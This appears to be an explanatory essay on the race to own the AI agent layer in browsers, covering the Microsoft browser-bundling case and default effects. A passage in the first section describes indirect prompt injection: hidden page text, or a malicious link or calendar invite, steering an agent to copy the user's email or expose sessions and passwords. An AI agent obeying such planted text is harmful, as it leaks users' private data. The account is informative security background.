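# Competition to own the AI agent layer, and its effect on safety standards

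## What is the agent layer, and who is competing to own it?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in several steps with limited supervision. For example, it can suggest a restaurant, as a chatbot can, and then find a free table and book it. The agent layer is the software between a person and the websites or apps they use. It decides what to click or type and then does it. It can run in a browser, an operating system or a desktop app, or on a company's servers. By the end of 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity all had products in this layer.

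Much of the competition has taken place in browsers, because people are already logged in there to their email, shopping and bank accounts. An agentic browser has an agent that can act on web pages, often inside those accounts. Google Chrome, by far the world's most used browser, became one in January 2026, at first for a small group of paying users.

### One task, from request to payment

Google's Chrome agent, called auto browse, runs on the company's Gemini models and came out on 28 January 2026. In Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), Charmaine D'Silva, a director of product at Google, described a user who plans a family holiday by having Gemini open airline and hotel sites and compare their prices.

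The user types the request into a panel at the side of the browser window. The browser sends the model the content of the page, the model picks an action (open this link, set that date), and the browser performs it and sends back the resulting page. One search on one airline's site may take many rounds of this loop, and the agent has to repeat the search for each site and each pair of dates.

After choosing a flight, the user has to fill in a form, which Google's auto browse can help with. Its launch post, *The new era of browsing*, includes an example in which the agent copies details from a PDF into a form. With the user's permission, the agent can also get a login from Google PasswordManager when a site requires one. Google designed auto browse to ask for confirmation, or hand the step back to the user, before it buys anything or posts on social media. One of Google's pictures shows a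 booking the agent has reached on the travel site Expedia, with a prompt in the side panel for the user to take over.

An agent needs a lot of access to do all this. To compare prices, it needs the content of the pages. To use a frequent-flyer account, it needs a logged-in session. A website recognises a returning customer by a cookie, a small file in the customer's browser, and it receives the same cookie whether the customer or the agent is clicking. Some agents also use browsing history. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI offered from October 2025 to August 2026, had optional "browser memories". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) explained that these let a user ask for all the job adverts they had viewed the week before. Agents may also need passwords and a way to pay. According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's newer agents, Dots, can sign in to sites through ChatGPT's own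 password manager or 1Password, and subscribers in the United States can complete purchases inside ChatGPT, with their approval, through a feature called Wallet.

The same access creates the main security problem of these products, indirect prompt injection, in which a third party puts text or an image on a page and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. For example, a hotel review could contain a line, invisible to human readers, that directs the agent to open the user's email and copy out a message. OpenAI warned Atlas users on launch day that hidden instructions in a webpage or an email could lead the agent to take data from sites where the user was logged in, and that the company's safeguards would not stop every such attack.

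Vendors have some choice about how they respond. A safety practice can become a shared standard, which all or most vendors follow because of agreement, market pressure or law, or a selling point, which one vendor offers and advertises to win users from rivals. The stop before payment already looks a little like a shared standard, since Google and OpenAI both have a version of it. Other practices are closer to selling points. When Meta launched its agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, it emphasized safety and privacy, as ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported, and it promoted the separate virtual machine (an isolated, simulated computer) on which each user's agent runs.

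### Why firms want the position

A person who searches for a flight picks from a page of results, while an agent given the same job returns a shortlist, or a booking that needs only a card number. The company behind the agent therefore strongly influences which sites get visits and which shop gets the sale. In *OpenAI sets Aug. 9 end date for ChatGPT Atlas*, Goodwin tells search marketers that when people research brands and complete tasks inside ChatGPT, OpenAI gains a way to shape what they discover outside ordinary search results. Google has been preparing for the same shift by working with retailers. It developed the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases by agents, with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and others, and Chrome is set to support it.

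Data is another motive. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser*, a column from the week Atlas appeared, explained it through the history of search. Each search produces data that improves the search engine, gives the company a place to advertise and ties the user a little more closely to its other products. Better results bring more searches, and rivals with less data find it hard to catch up. OpenAI wanted the same cycle for ChatGPT. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, but many of them used ChatGPT through Chrome, and Google was adding more and more of ChatGPT's functions to that browser. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Platformer cited, read Atlas as an attempt to gain distribution and data. On this view, the agent may eventually replace the search box, and a company without a browser needs another company's permission to put its agent in one.

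The data motive is more complicated for Meta, which makes its money from advertising. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that the company promised at launch to keep people's conversations with the agent separate from its advertising business. An agent that knows a person's calendar, budget and unfinished purchases would be an unusually good source of data for advertisers, so Meta gives up something valuable for as long as it keeps the promise.

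Holding this position is expensive for now. Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, described the abilities behind Dots as "compute-heavy", and OpenAI first sold them only with its $100-a-month plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December 2026, after finding ways to send easier tasks to cheaper models. OpenAI reportedly expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year. Companies are accepting such costs before anyone knows how much people will delegate. In August 2025, Perplexity even made an unsolicited offer of $34.5 billion in cash for Chrome itself, according to Babu's *Google adds Gemini to Chrome browser after avoiding antitrust breakup*. Perplexity already had a browser with an agent, so the bid is better evidence of what it thought it was missing than of what Chrome is worth.

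### The places where an agent can sit

A default is the option that applies unless the user changes it, and the default effect is people's tendency to stay with that option, whatever the cause. Bundling means supplying one product along with another, so a bundled agent is one that ships as part of a browser or operating system that people already use for other reasons. A stand-alone AI browser, by contrast, is one that a company builds around its agent and that users have to install and switch to. People can also use several rival products side by side, which economists call multi-homing. For example, someone can keep Chrome, with Gemini in its panel, and still use ChatGPT for the day's errands.

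| Where the agent sits | Examples | What a new user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a widely used browser | Gemini in Chrome, with auto browse; Copilot in Edge | Open a panel in a browser already on the computer; auto browse launched for paying subscribers only |
| In a stand-alone AI browser | Perplexity's Comet | Install a new browser and move to it |
| In an extension to another company's browser | ChatGPT extension for Chrome; Claude for Chrome | Add the extension and keep the browser |
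| In an app or in the cloud | ChatGPT desktop app; OpenAI's Dots; Meta's Muse | Open the app and connect accounts |

Of the bundled agents, Google's has the largest potential audience. Its auto browse feature began as a preview for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, with a daily limit on agentic actions (9to5Google, 2026). Sample tasks included finding party supplies on Etsy for no more than $75, registering a team from a roster, and collecting quotes from plumbers. Microsoft has also built its assistant, Copilot, into Edge, the browser that comes with Windows.

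Comet, which Perplexity launched on 9 July 2025, is the main survivor among stand-alone AI browsers. According to Clubic's analysis *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026), Comet had lost its early momentum a year after its launch, and another contender, Dia, had withdrawn to the business market.

For a company without a browser, an extension is the cheapest way to put an agent in one. Anthropic did this with Claude for Chrome. OpenAI's extension summarises pages and automates tasks within Chrome, and Pal (2026) presented it as a direct challenge to Gemini's side panel in *ChatGPT is coming for one of Google’s smartest Chrome features*.

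Cloud agents do not use the user's browser. Muse runs on a dedicated secure computer with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse*. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, compared it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email and calendar on command. A Dot also has its own cloud computer and can keep working on a task between conversations, as Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) explained; the user can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a typical example: the agent notices that a television the user bought some weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match policy and, after the user approves, starts a refund request. Anthropic released a research preview of its own cloud agent, Claude Duet, on 21 October 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Takes Dots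 to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

Cloud agents are bundled with existing products too. People can reach Muse through WhatsApp, which many of them already open every day. OpenAI switches Dots on by default for its Enterprise customers, and the new ChatGPT phone app has a Dots tab in its bottom row. Ortiz, a technology reporter who says she was one of the bigger sceptics about agents, became a convert after she clicked that tab at random one day. One reporter's experience proves little, but it illustrates how placement wins users without anyone having to persuade them to install anything.

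### How large the incumbents are

The network company Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, publishes the share of requests that come from each browser, and tries to leave out bots. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026) and its companion piece, TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), give these figures for July to September 2026:

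| Share of human web traffic | All devices | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 68.60% | 67.88% | 69.23% |
| Safari | 17.77% | 6.84% | 26.49% |
| Edge | 6.93% | 15.63% | 0.00% |
| Firefox | 3.65% | 7.40% | 0.66% |

The other widely used tracker, StatCounter, counts page views on sites that carry its tag. Neither tracker counts people. StatCounter's September 2026 figures for Chrome are a little lower, at 66.36% overall and 65.09% on desktop. Chrome's share is below these averages in some rich countries. In the United States, it had 56.6% of human traffic in June 2026, because so many people there own iPhones.

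The trend in Chrome's desktop share is harder to read than its level because StatCounter and Cloudflare disagree on whether it fell. ITdaily's *Google Chrome Dominates Global Browser Market with 72 Percent* reports that StatCounter had Chrome at a record 71.86% on 1 October 2025, three weeks before Atlas came out. By September 2026, StatCounter's figure was 65.09%. Cloudflare's figure rose from 67.71% to 67.88% over about the same period, so it would be rash to attribute any of StatCounter's drop to AI browsers. Cloudflare's table also has no separate row for Atlas or Comet. Both use Chromium, the open-source code on which Google also builds Chrome, and any Chromium browser that identifies itself to websites as Chrome adds to Chrome's total.

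### Atlas, October 2025 to August 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which worked on its own virtual computer in the cloud and prompted the user to log in to websites when necessary (MacRumors, 2025). On 21 October 2025 it launched Atlas, a browser that let the agent work where the user's logins already were. Atlas was free worldwide on macOS, with Windows, iOS and Android versions to come. On first opening it, users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their old browser. Agent mode was a preview for paying customers. OpenAI barred the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files or installing extensions, and users could run it in a logged-out mode so that it had no access to their accounts. OpenAI presented the launch as a step towards agents doing most of people's web use.

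OpenAI began replacing Atlas within months. It released a separate app for Codex, its coding agent, and in April 2026 gave it a built-in browser. On 9 July the company announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, nine and a half months after its launch. Browsing, the work agent and Codex would all be in one ChatGPT desktop app, and people who preferred Chrome could use the extension. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI's notice to users, gave them about thirty days to export their bookmarks by hand and suggested moving them to Chrome.

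Atlas failed mostly because it offered people too little benefit to overcome their habit of using Chrome. Most commentators point to the difficulty of getting anyone to leave Chrome, but moving one's data was easy, since Atlas imported nearly everything and accepted extensions from Chrome's own store. Platformer wrote in the first week that Atlas was so similar to Chrome that it was unclear why anyone would bother to change. People could already use ChatGPT in a tab, in a phone app, in a desktop app or through an extension, and the one thing Atlas added, the agent, was painfully slow at that stage. The Browser Company, which makes Dia, had met the same indifference with its earlier browser, Arc, which had barely passed a million App Store downloads after years of redesign. A much better agent could persuade people to switch even if their habit stayed as strong as ever.

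The restriction to macOS must have limited Atlas's reach, but it explains less than one might expect, because many Mac users had already switched from the browser that came with their machine. Chrome accounts for 57.9% of human traffic on macOS and Safari for 35.5%, according to the Cloudflare figures in TechnologyChecker's analysis. Chrome gained 3.8 points on the Mac between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, mostly from Safari, though some of that gain could be Atlas if Cloudflare counted it as Chrome. Comet's record also suggests that availability explains less than one might expect. It reached the iPhone in March 2026 and rose to third place in the American App Store, but still lost momentum.

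Quick imitation by Google also doesn't fit the dates very well. Google had announced agentic features for Chrome in September 2025, a month before Atlas existed, and TechSpot traced the design of auto browse to Project Mariner, an earlier Google experiment with agents. Babu described the September announcement as partly a response to agentic browsers such as Perplexity's, so competition probably hurried Google, but Atlas was not the cause. Auto browse arrived 99 days after Atlas and only for paying users in the US, which left most Chrome users with no comparable agent that winter. Expectation may have mattered more, because people who believed Chrome would soon do the same thing had a good reason to wait.

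OpenAI says it changed strategy, replacing several desktop products with one that builds in the lessons of Atlas. That is true but incomplete, and it is compatible with the other explanations, because a company whose browser had taken off would be unlikely to have folded it into another app. OpenAI didn't say in the notice how many people used Atlas, so we can't tell whether it failed or was a modest success that OpenAI no longer wanted to maintain. Maintenance was a real burden. OpenAI reminded users that browsers need continual security work, and urged them not to stay on one that might stop receiving updates.

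Security concerns may also have put people off. Clubic attributes part of Comet's decline to findings by Zenity Labs and LayerX in March 2026 that a malicious link or calendar invitation could make its agent expose Gmail sessions and passwords. Simon Willison, a developer who has written about prompt injection for years, would not trust Atlas or any of its rivals until security researchers had tested them thoroughly. It is unknown how many ordinary users shared this worry. It would apply equally to an agent in Chrome, so it could explain why people were slow to use agents at all, but not why they stayed with Chrome.

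The best explanation is that habit and the small benefit of switching kept people on their old browsers, and that OpenAI changed strategy as a result. OpenAI started with 800 million weekly users, a famous name and a free browser that imported nearly everything from the old one. That is about as good a position in distribution as an outsider could hope for, yet OpenAI still gave up the browser and kept the agent. Nobody has to change browser to use the desktop app, the extension or Dots.

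A single closure with several causes cannot show how strong an incumbent browser's pull is. It also doesn't show whether people use the agent that comes with Chrome. Browser share measures how many people have the agent panel within reach, and the number who open it and give it a task could be much smaller. Edge is a reason for caution. It comes with every Windows PC and has included Copilot for some time, yet StatCounter's figures show its share of desktop use falling from 11.73% to 10.37% in autumn 2025. Cloudflare's figures show it rising from 14.22% to 15.63% over the following year, but both sources put it far behind Chrome.

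OpenAI's retreat made it more dependent on Google. Atlas was OpenAI's own browser, though the underlying code came from Google. OpenAI's extension now runs inside Chrome, next to Gemini, and can do only what Google allows extensions to do.

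## What did the Microsoft case decide about bundling a browser?

Netscape, which made the first widely popular commercial web browser, was in a similar position in the 1990s. Its browser, Navigator, ran on Windows, but Microsoft controlled Windows and wanted people to use its own browser, Internet Explorer. In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The courts found several of Microsoft's methods illegal, including making Internet Explorer hard to remove and signing deals that kept Navigator off new computers. They never decided whether Microsoft could lawfully include a browser with Windows.

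The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, set out the facts in *Findings of Fact* (1999). Seven appeal judges of the D.C. Circuit then ruled on the legal questions in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001).

### The first browser war, 1994 to 1998

Netscape released Navigator on 15 December 1994, and it soon became by far the most used browser. Microsoft had no browser until July 1995, but its share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs stayed above 90% throughout the decade. In June 1995 its executives visited Netscape and proposed that it build on the internet technology in Windows 95 instead of offering software developers its own, in return for early technical help. Netscape declined. Microsoft then withheld a programming interface that Navigator needed, providing it only in late October, and Netscape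 missed most of the holiday season.

Microsoft also improved Internet Explorer, spending more than $100 million a year on it and increasing the team from five or six developers to more than a thousand. The first version was clearly worse than Navigator, but by late 1997 about as many reviewers preferred Internet Explorer as Navigator. Microsoft had considered selling the browser in an add-on package for Windows 95, but decided to give it away, knowing that Netscape earned a significant part of its revenue from browser licences.

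Most people got their browser either from the computer maker, who installed it before sale, or from their internet access provider, who supplied it with the sign-up software. Microsoft's Windows licence barred computer makers from removing Internet Explorer. Microsoft also offered access providers a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted its browser. AOL, a very large provider, got that place and a payment for each subscriber it converted to Internet Explorer, and agreed to supply no more than 15% of its subscribers with any other browser. Microsoft eventually had exclusive deals with fourteen of the top fifteen access providers in North America. That left Netscape with downloads, which were slow and often failed, and discs sent through the post. People used fewer than 2% of such discs as intended.

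Microsoft also put pressure on Apple. In 1997, when many people doubted that Apple would survive, Microsoft threatened to stop making Office for the Mac. That August, Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the Mac's default browser and to keep rival browsers' icons off the desktop, and Microsoft promised to keep updating Office for the Mac for at least five years.

| Share of browser use | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Basis |
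|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | around 5% | Estimates used by Microsoft |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Estimates used by Microsoft |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | Adverts loaded, as counted by the firm AdKnowledge |

Microsoft's expert economist disputed the trend with survey data that put Navigator's share at 55% or 56% for most of 1997. Jackson gave the surveys no weight, because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own executives believed the other figures. By November 1998 Netscape had agreed to a takeover by AOL.

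In his findings for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Jackson attributed only part of the reversal to Microsoft's tactics. He found that it probably would not have happened if Internet Explorer had stayed worse than Navigator, and that including the browser with Windows at no extra charge probably helped. But Internet Explorer's share began rising faster months before version 4.0, the first to win many reviews against Navigator, so better quality can't be the main explanation. The timing is less useful for separating the effect of the deals from the effect of a free, good-enough browser that was already on the machine. Jackson believed that without the deals and restrictions Internet Explorer would have gained users but not overtaken Navigator in three years, though he did not estimate the size of either effect.

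### Why a browser threatened Windows

The government's case was mainly about the market for operating systems. It argued that Microsoft had attacked Navigator in order to protect Windows.

Windows was hard to compete with because of what Jackson called the "applications barrier to entry." People choose an operating system that runs many programs, and developers write for the system with the most users, since adapting a program to another system is slow and expensive. Windows had more than 70,000 programs and Apple's Mac about 12,000. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to its OS/2 Warp system, but gave up in 1996. At its peak, OS/2 Warp had about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market.

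Programs use an operating system through application programming interfaces, or APIs, which give them ready-made functions such as displaying text. Navigator offered developers some APIs of its own. Software of this kind, which runs on top of an operating system and supports other programs in turn, is known as middleware. The government's theory was that middleware could remove the barrier in four steps:

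1. People install Navigator on their Windows PCs to use the web. The U.S. Department of Justice stressed that a browser could spread as a complement to Windows, without first having to replace it.
2. Once Navigator has enough users, developers write programs that rely on its APIs instead of those in Windows.
3. Those programs also run on other systems, because Netscape had adapted Navigator to more than fifteen of them.
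4. Buyers can then choose an operating system on price and quality, without worrying about which programs it runs.

Microsoft could stop this at the second step by keeping Navigator's share low, even if it never earned anything from Internet Explorer. This theory explains why Microsoft gave a prized position on the desktop to AOL, which competed with its own online service. It also explains why Microsoft delayed Windows 98 so that it could ship with Internet Explorer 4.0 tightly attached, even though this held back support for new hardware that customers wanted. Jackson found that the hope of selling more copies of Windows could not account for the expense, since a PC with Navigator was just as ready for the internet.

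The weak point was that the threat to Windows was still remote. Netscape distributed Java, a programming technology from Sun Microsystems, with its Navigator browser. Together, Navigator and Java had fewer than a thousand APIs, compared with nearly ten thousand in Windows 98. Jackson himself found too little evidence that they would already have created real competition for Windows if Microsoft had not interfered.

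Microsoft argued on appeal that this finding defeated the government's case. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, reasoning that nobody can reconstruct how a young product would have developed, and that requiring the government to do so would give monopolists a reason to eliminate rivals as early as possible. The government only had to show that Navigator and Java were plausible future threats and that excluding such threats could help a company keep its monopoly. The judges admitted that this was a "rather edentulous" (toothless) test of causation, and they wanted stronger proof before a court ordered a remedy as drastic as a break-up.

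### The four-step test

Having a monopoly is legal in the United States. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep one by excluding rivals through something other than a better product or good business. To tell the two apart, the D.C. Circuit set out a test in which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The government must show that the conduct harms the competitive process and thereby consumers. Harm to a competitor is not enough.
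2. If it does, the company can offer a justification, such as greater efficiency or a more attractive product. The justification must be genuine.
3. The government can then try to rebut it.
4. If the justification stands, the government must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The judges looked at the effect of each act and used evidence of intent only to help predict that effect, so Microsoft's embarrassing emails mattered less than one might expect. One executive had promised to make running any other browser on Windows "a jolting experience", but the judges did not hold Microsoft liable for the part of Windows 98 that came closest to doing this.

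### What was legal and what was not

| What Microsoft did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forbade computer makers to remove Internet Explorer's icon, change the first start-up sequence or promote rivals on the desktop | Unlawful | This closed an efficient route to users, and copyright was no excuse |
| Forbade computer makers to launch another interface automatically in place of the Windows desktop | Lawful | Hiding the desktop would drastically alter Microsoft's copyrighted work |
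| Left Internet Explorer out of Add/Remove Programs in Windows 98 | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |
| Put browser code and Windows code in the same files | Unlawful | Microsoft offered no justification |
| Opened Internet Explorer in some situations when the user had chosen another default | No liability | The government did not answer Microsoft's technical reasons |
| Gave the browser away and paid access providers to win users for it | Lawful | An attractive price is normal competition, and the government did not argue on appeal that this one was predatory |
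| Made exclusive deals with access providers, software developers and Apple | Unlawful | The deals helped keep Navigator too small to threaten Windows |
| Made promotional deals with websites | Lawful | The evidence showed no substantial effect on Navigator's share |

The court also found some of Microsoft's conduct toward Java legal and some illegal. Microsoft could build a version of Java incompatible with Sun's, because Microsoft's version ran programs faster on Windows. But it broke the law by misleading developers into writing Windows-only programs and by threatening Intel for helping Sun.

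The rule about icons had a large effect because of customer support costs. Some beginners who found two browsers on a new PC would call the manufacturer to ask which one to use, and these calls were expensive in a business with thin margins. A manufacturer that couldn't remove Internet Explorer therefore had good reason not to add Navigator. Many manufacturers resented the restrictions. Hewlett-Packard wrote to Microsoft in March 1997 that it would have switched suppliers if it had had a choice.

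Microsoft also kept Internet Explorer on the machine by leaving it out of Add/Remove Programs and mixing its code with that of Windows. The D.C. Circuit wrote that courts should be very sceptical of claims that a product's design harms competition, because companies would innovate less if they feared being sued over their designs. But Windows 95 had let users uninstall the browser, and Microsoft named no benefit from removing that option.

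At the trial, the computer scientist Edward Felten showed that the browser could still be removed. He wrote a program that disabled all twenty-one ways he knew of to start browsing in Windows 98. The rest of the system kept working, ran slightly faster and used about 20% less memory. Microsoft found ways to start the browser that Felten had missed, and objected that he had only hidden it, since nearly all the code was still on the disk. Judge Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia replied that code gives users nothing unless the computer runs it. He concluded that Microsoft could have offered Windows 98 without a browser and let people add whichever one they liked. He also found that mixing the browser's code with Windows had made the system less stable and secure.

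Unlike the conduct above, Microsoft's override of the user's default browser was excused on appeal. Someone who had chosen Navigator would still get Internet Explorer when opening the Windows help system or Windows Update, or when moving from a folder on the PC to a web page. Microsoft explained that help and updates relied on ActiveX, a technology Navigator did not support, and that the move from folder to web was meant to happen in a single window. Jackson had found that the override confused users and exposed them to security risks they had tried to avoid. The appeal judges agreed that it harmed competition, but they excused it because the government had not replied to the technical reasons and so could not meet the third and fourth steps of the test. They did not approve overriding a user's choice in general, and a better-prepared plaintiff might have won the point.

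The exclusive deals were the easiest part of the case for the government. Courts usually require a contract to close off roughly 40% or 50% of a market before they find it illegal under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers agreements that restrain trade. The D.C. Circuit held that a monopolist's contracts can be illegal under Section 2 even if they close off a smaller share. Microsoft's only explanation for its deals with internet access providers was that it wanted to keep developers focused on Windows, which the judges took to mean that it wanted to keep its power.

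### Why the tying claim went back to the trial court

Tying means supplying one product only together with another. Jackson had held that Microsoft illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows. He applied a strict rule that makes a tie illegal, whatever its benefits, if the two products are separate, the seller has market power in the first, buyers have no choice about taking the second, and the tie affects a substantial volume of trade.

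The hard question was whether Windows and a browser were separate products. The Supreme Court had faced that kind of question in 1984, in a case about a hospital that required surgical patients to use a particular group of anaesthetists. Its test was whether enough people wanted to buy the two things separately, and many people did want to choose their own browser. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that when a company first combines two things, customers have always bought them separately, so the test counts against any new combination, however useful. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor, for example, could have failed it.

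The judges also noted that nearly all competing operating systems came with browsers. A company without market power gains nothing from forcing an unwanted extra on its customers, so the practice probably had benefits. For instance, developers could count on every machine having the browser's APIs. The court therefore held that the strict rule did not suit software platforms. It sent the claim back to be analyzed under the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the actual harm against the benefits.

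The government would have had a hard time proving its claim that Microsoft illegally tied Internet Explorer to Windows. It had to show harm to competition in the browser market, whereas until then it had needed to show harm only to competition with Windows. It had already lost a related claim, that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because it had never properly defined the browser market or shown that newcomers would struggle to enter it. The court barred it from fixing those gaps when the tying claim was retried. In September 2001 the Justice Department dropped the tying claim to get a remedy sooner, so no court ever weighed the harms and benefits of bundling Internet Explorer.

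### Remedies: a break-up, a settlement and a ballot

In June 2000 Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for everything else, including Internet Explorer. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the order for three reasons. Jackson had refused to hold a hearing to take further evidence on the remedy, although Microsoft offered twenty-three witnesses. He had explained his decision in four paragraphs, without showing how a break-up would restore competition. Finally, the appeals court had overturned or reopened two of the three violations on which the order rested. The court also took Jackson off the case for giving secret interviews to journalists while it was under way. The judges doubted that a break-up was suitable for a company that had always been a single unit. They also remarked that the six years since the first disputed conduct "seems like an eternity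 in the computer industry".

The Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up and reached a settlement, which a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, approved in November 2002. Microsoft had to let computer makers and users hide Internet Explorer and set a rival as the default. It could not punish computer makers for promoting other companies' software. It also had to disclose the APIs that its own middleware used, with an exception for security. Windows could still open Internet Explorer when the user's chosen browser lacked a function that a task required. Parts of the settlement stayed in force until 2011.

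The settlement did not require Microsoft to remove the browser's code from Windows, even though the appeals court had ruled that mixing the two sets of code was illegal. Massachusetts appealed on this and other points. In *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Microsoft* (2004), Chief Judge Ginsburg, writing for a court of six judges, upheld the settlement's approach. The harm came from the browser's visible presence, which discouraged manufacturers from adding another, so letting manufacturers hide Microsoft's browser was enough. The remedy sensibly matched the harm, but it came late, when Navigator was almost gone.

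The European Union took up the question of browser bundling after the Americans dropped it. In 2004 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had ruled that Microsoft illegally tied its media player to Windows, and a court upheld that decision in 2007. The remedy was a version of Windows without the player, which hardly anyone bought. When Opera, a Norwegian browser company, complained about Internet Explorer, the Commission wanted a remedy that users would see. In December 2009 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft without ruling that the company had broken the law. For five years, Microsoft would show European Windows users who had Internet Explorer as their default a choice screen, also called the browser ballot, that offered them rival browsers.

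Microsoft broke the commitment when an update to Windows 7 left out the choice screen from May 2011 to July 2012. More than 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft called this a technical error and accepted responsibility. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine against any company for breaking such a commitment. The long lapse shows why someone outside a company needs to check that it offers users the choice it is required to offer.

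### The same test for an agent in Chrome

A government that challenged Google for bundling an agent with Chrome would first have to identify the monopoly that the bundling protects. The obvious candidate is search, since an American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly there.

An agent could weaken Google's position in search much as a browser could have weakened Windows. A person who has ChatGPT find and book a hotel may never see a page of Google results or the adverts on it. Like Navigator, the agent can also spread as a complement, because people can add ChatGPT's extension to Chrome without giving up anything they already use. The causation test helps the government, which would have to prove only that ChatGPT was a plausible threat and that excluding such threats could help Google keep its monopoly. It would not have to prove that ChatGPT would have displaced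 Google's search engine.

Gemini's side panel also gives Google the kind of distribution advantage among Chrome's users that mattered for browsers in the 1990s. Jackson found that people tend to use whichever browser is easiest to reach and see little reason to look for another once they have one that works.

Google's use of that position is less like Microsoft's conduct. Most of the illegal acts of the 1990s restricted computer makers, access providers or users who wanted to uninstall a program. Adding an agent to Chrome is closer to giving Internet Explorer away, which the court allowed. OpenAI and Anthropic can reach Chrome's users through extensions, which are much easier to install than Navigator was over a telephone line. That would not be a complete defence, because Netscape could also reach everyone by download, and the D.C. Circuit found that Microsoft had still closed the cost-efficient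 routes. But extensions are open to Google's rivals and look like an efficient route.

Two other differences partly favour Google. People on Windows and Mac have to install Chrome themselves, and most did so on a machine that already had a browser, but this argument is much weaker on Android phones, which usually come with Chrome. Google's rivals are also far richer than Netscape, which relied on licence fees and could not afford a long contest against a free product. A rival's wealth would not excuse an illegal act, because the law protects competition rather than particular companies, but it does make it harder to show that bundling alone would shut the rival out.

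The best case against Google would be about access to Chrome. Google decides what extensions may do in the browser, and it can give Gemini abilities that no extension has. If that made a rival's agent slower or clumsier, people would choose Gemini without a fair comparison, much as the Windows 98 override made Navigator seem unreliable. The harm would come early, while people are still forming habits, so a government that waited for clear evidence could again impose a remedy only after the rival has gone.

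Google's best defense is that companies without a monopoly also build agents into their browsers. Microsoft has put Copilot in Edge, which has a much smaller share than Chrome, and Perplexity built Comet around an agent. By the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, this suggests that customers benefit from the combination, since a built-in agent can work on the page that is already open. A refusal to give extensions all of Gemini's abilities would also be hard to attack, because the Supreme Court took a narrow view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) of when a monopolist must help its rivals. If Google cited security as its reason, the government would have to rebut that or show that the harm outweighed the benefit, which it failed to do over the Windows 98 override.

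Google has the stronger case as long as it only bundles the agent. That would change if it made the agent impossible to remove, restricted rival extensions without good reason, or paid phone makers to keep other agents out. A tying claim would also require evidence of how many people use Gemini only because it is already there. The government lacked good evidence of this kind about browsers in 2001. The appeal judges saw no proof that people were more reluctant to switch browsers than to switch brands of breakfast cereal.

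## How strongly do defaults hold users?

Since the Microsoft case, economists have measured how people respond to being asked to choose a browser or search engine, and to having the default changed for them. Asking usually reduces use of the dominant product only a little, while changing the default reduces it a lot. The nuisance of switching doesn't fully explain why people keep defaults, because a choice screen removes that nuisance and still usually has little effect. Many people seem to stay because they have never tried the alternative and don't expect to like it.

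### Why people keep what they are given

Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, measures a default effect by comparing the share of people who use a product when it is preset with the share who would pick it if they had to choose. Someone who has Google as the default but would choose it anyway does not count toward the effect.

Someone whose browser sends every search to Google may know of an engine they would like slightly better, but reasonably decide that finding the setting isn't worth the trouble. That effort is a switching cost. They may also never think about which engine they use. Tech Policy Press' *Google Search Antitrust Ruling Is a Triumph for Behavioral Economics* describes a 2015 study in which researchers secretly changed the search engine on people's iPhones from Google to Bing, and 12 of the 26 users did not notice. Google's own researchers reported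 in 2020 that more than half of American iPhone users were unsure which search engine Safari used.

Some people may take the default as advice, assuming the browser's maker picked something good. Others underrate rivals because they have never used them. Economists call a product an experience good if people learn its quality by using it, and a default keeps people from trying the alternatives.

| Why the person stays | What would help |
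|---|---|
| Changing the setting takes effort | A one-click switch that also moves the person's data |
| They don't notice or they forget | A screen that they have to answer |
| They take the default as advice | A neutral list in random order |
| They underrate a rival they have never tried | A period of actually using it |

None of the experiments below isolates the advice effect. That effect would be hard to distinguish from a low opinion of rivals, since a person may think less of Bing because Chrome comes with Google.

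### An experiment with Google and Bing

The most informative study paid people to change search engine. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel, in spring 2024. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and the final analysis covers the 1,461 who kept it for two months and met the other conditions. About 96% used Google for most of their searches, and the researchers randomly assigned these people to four groups.

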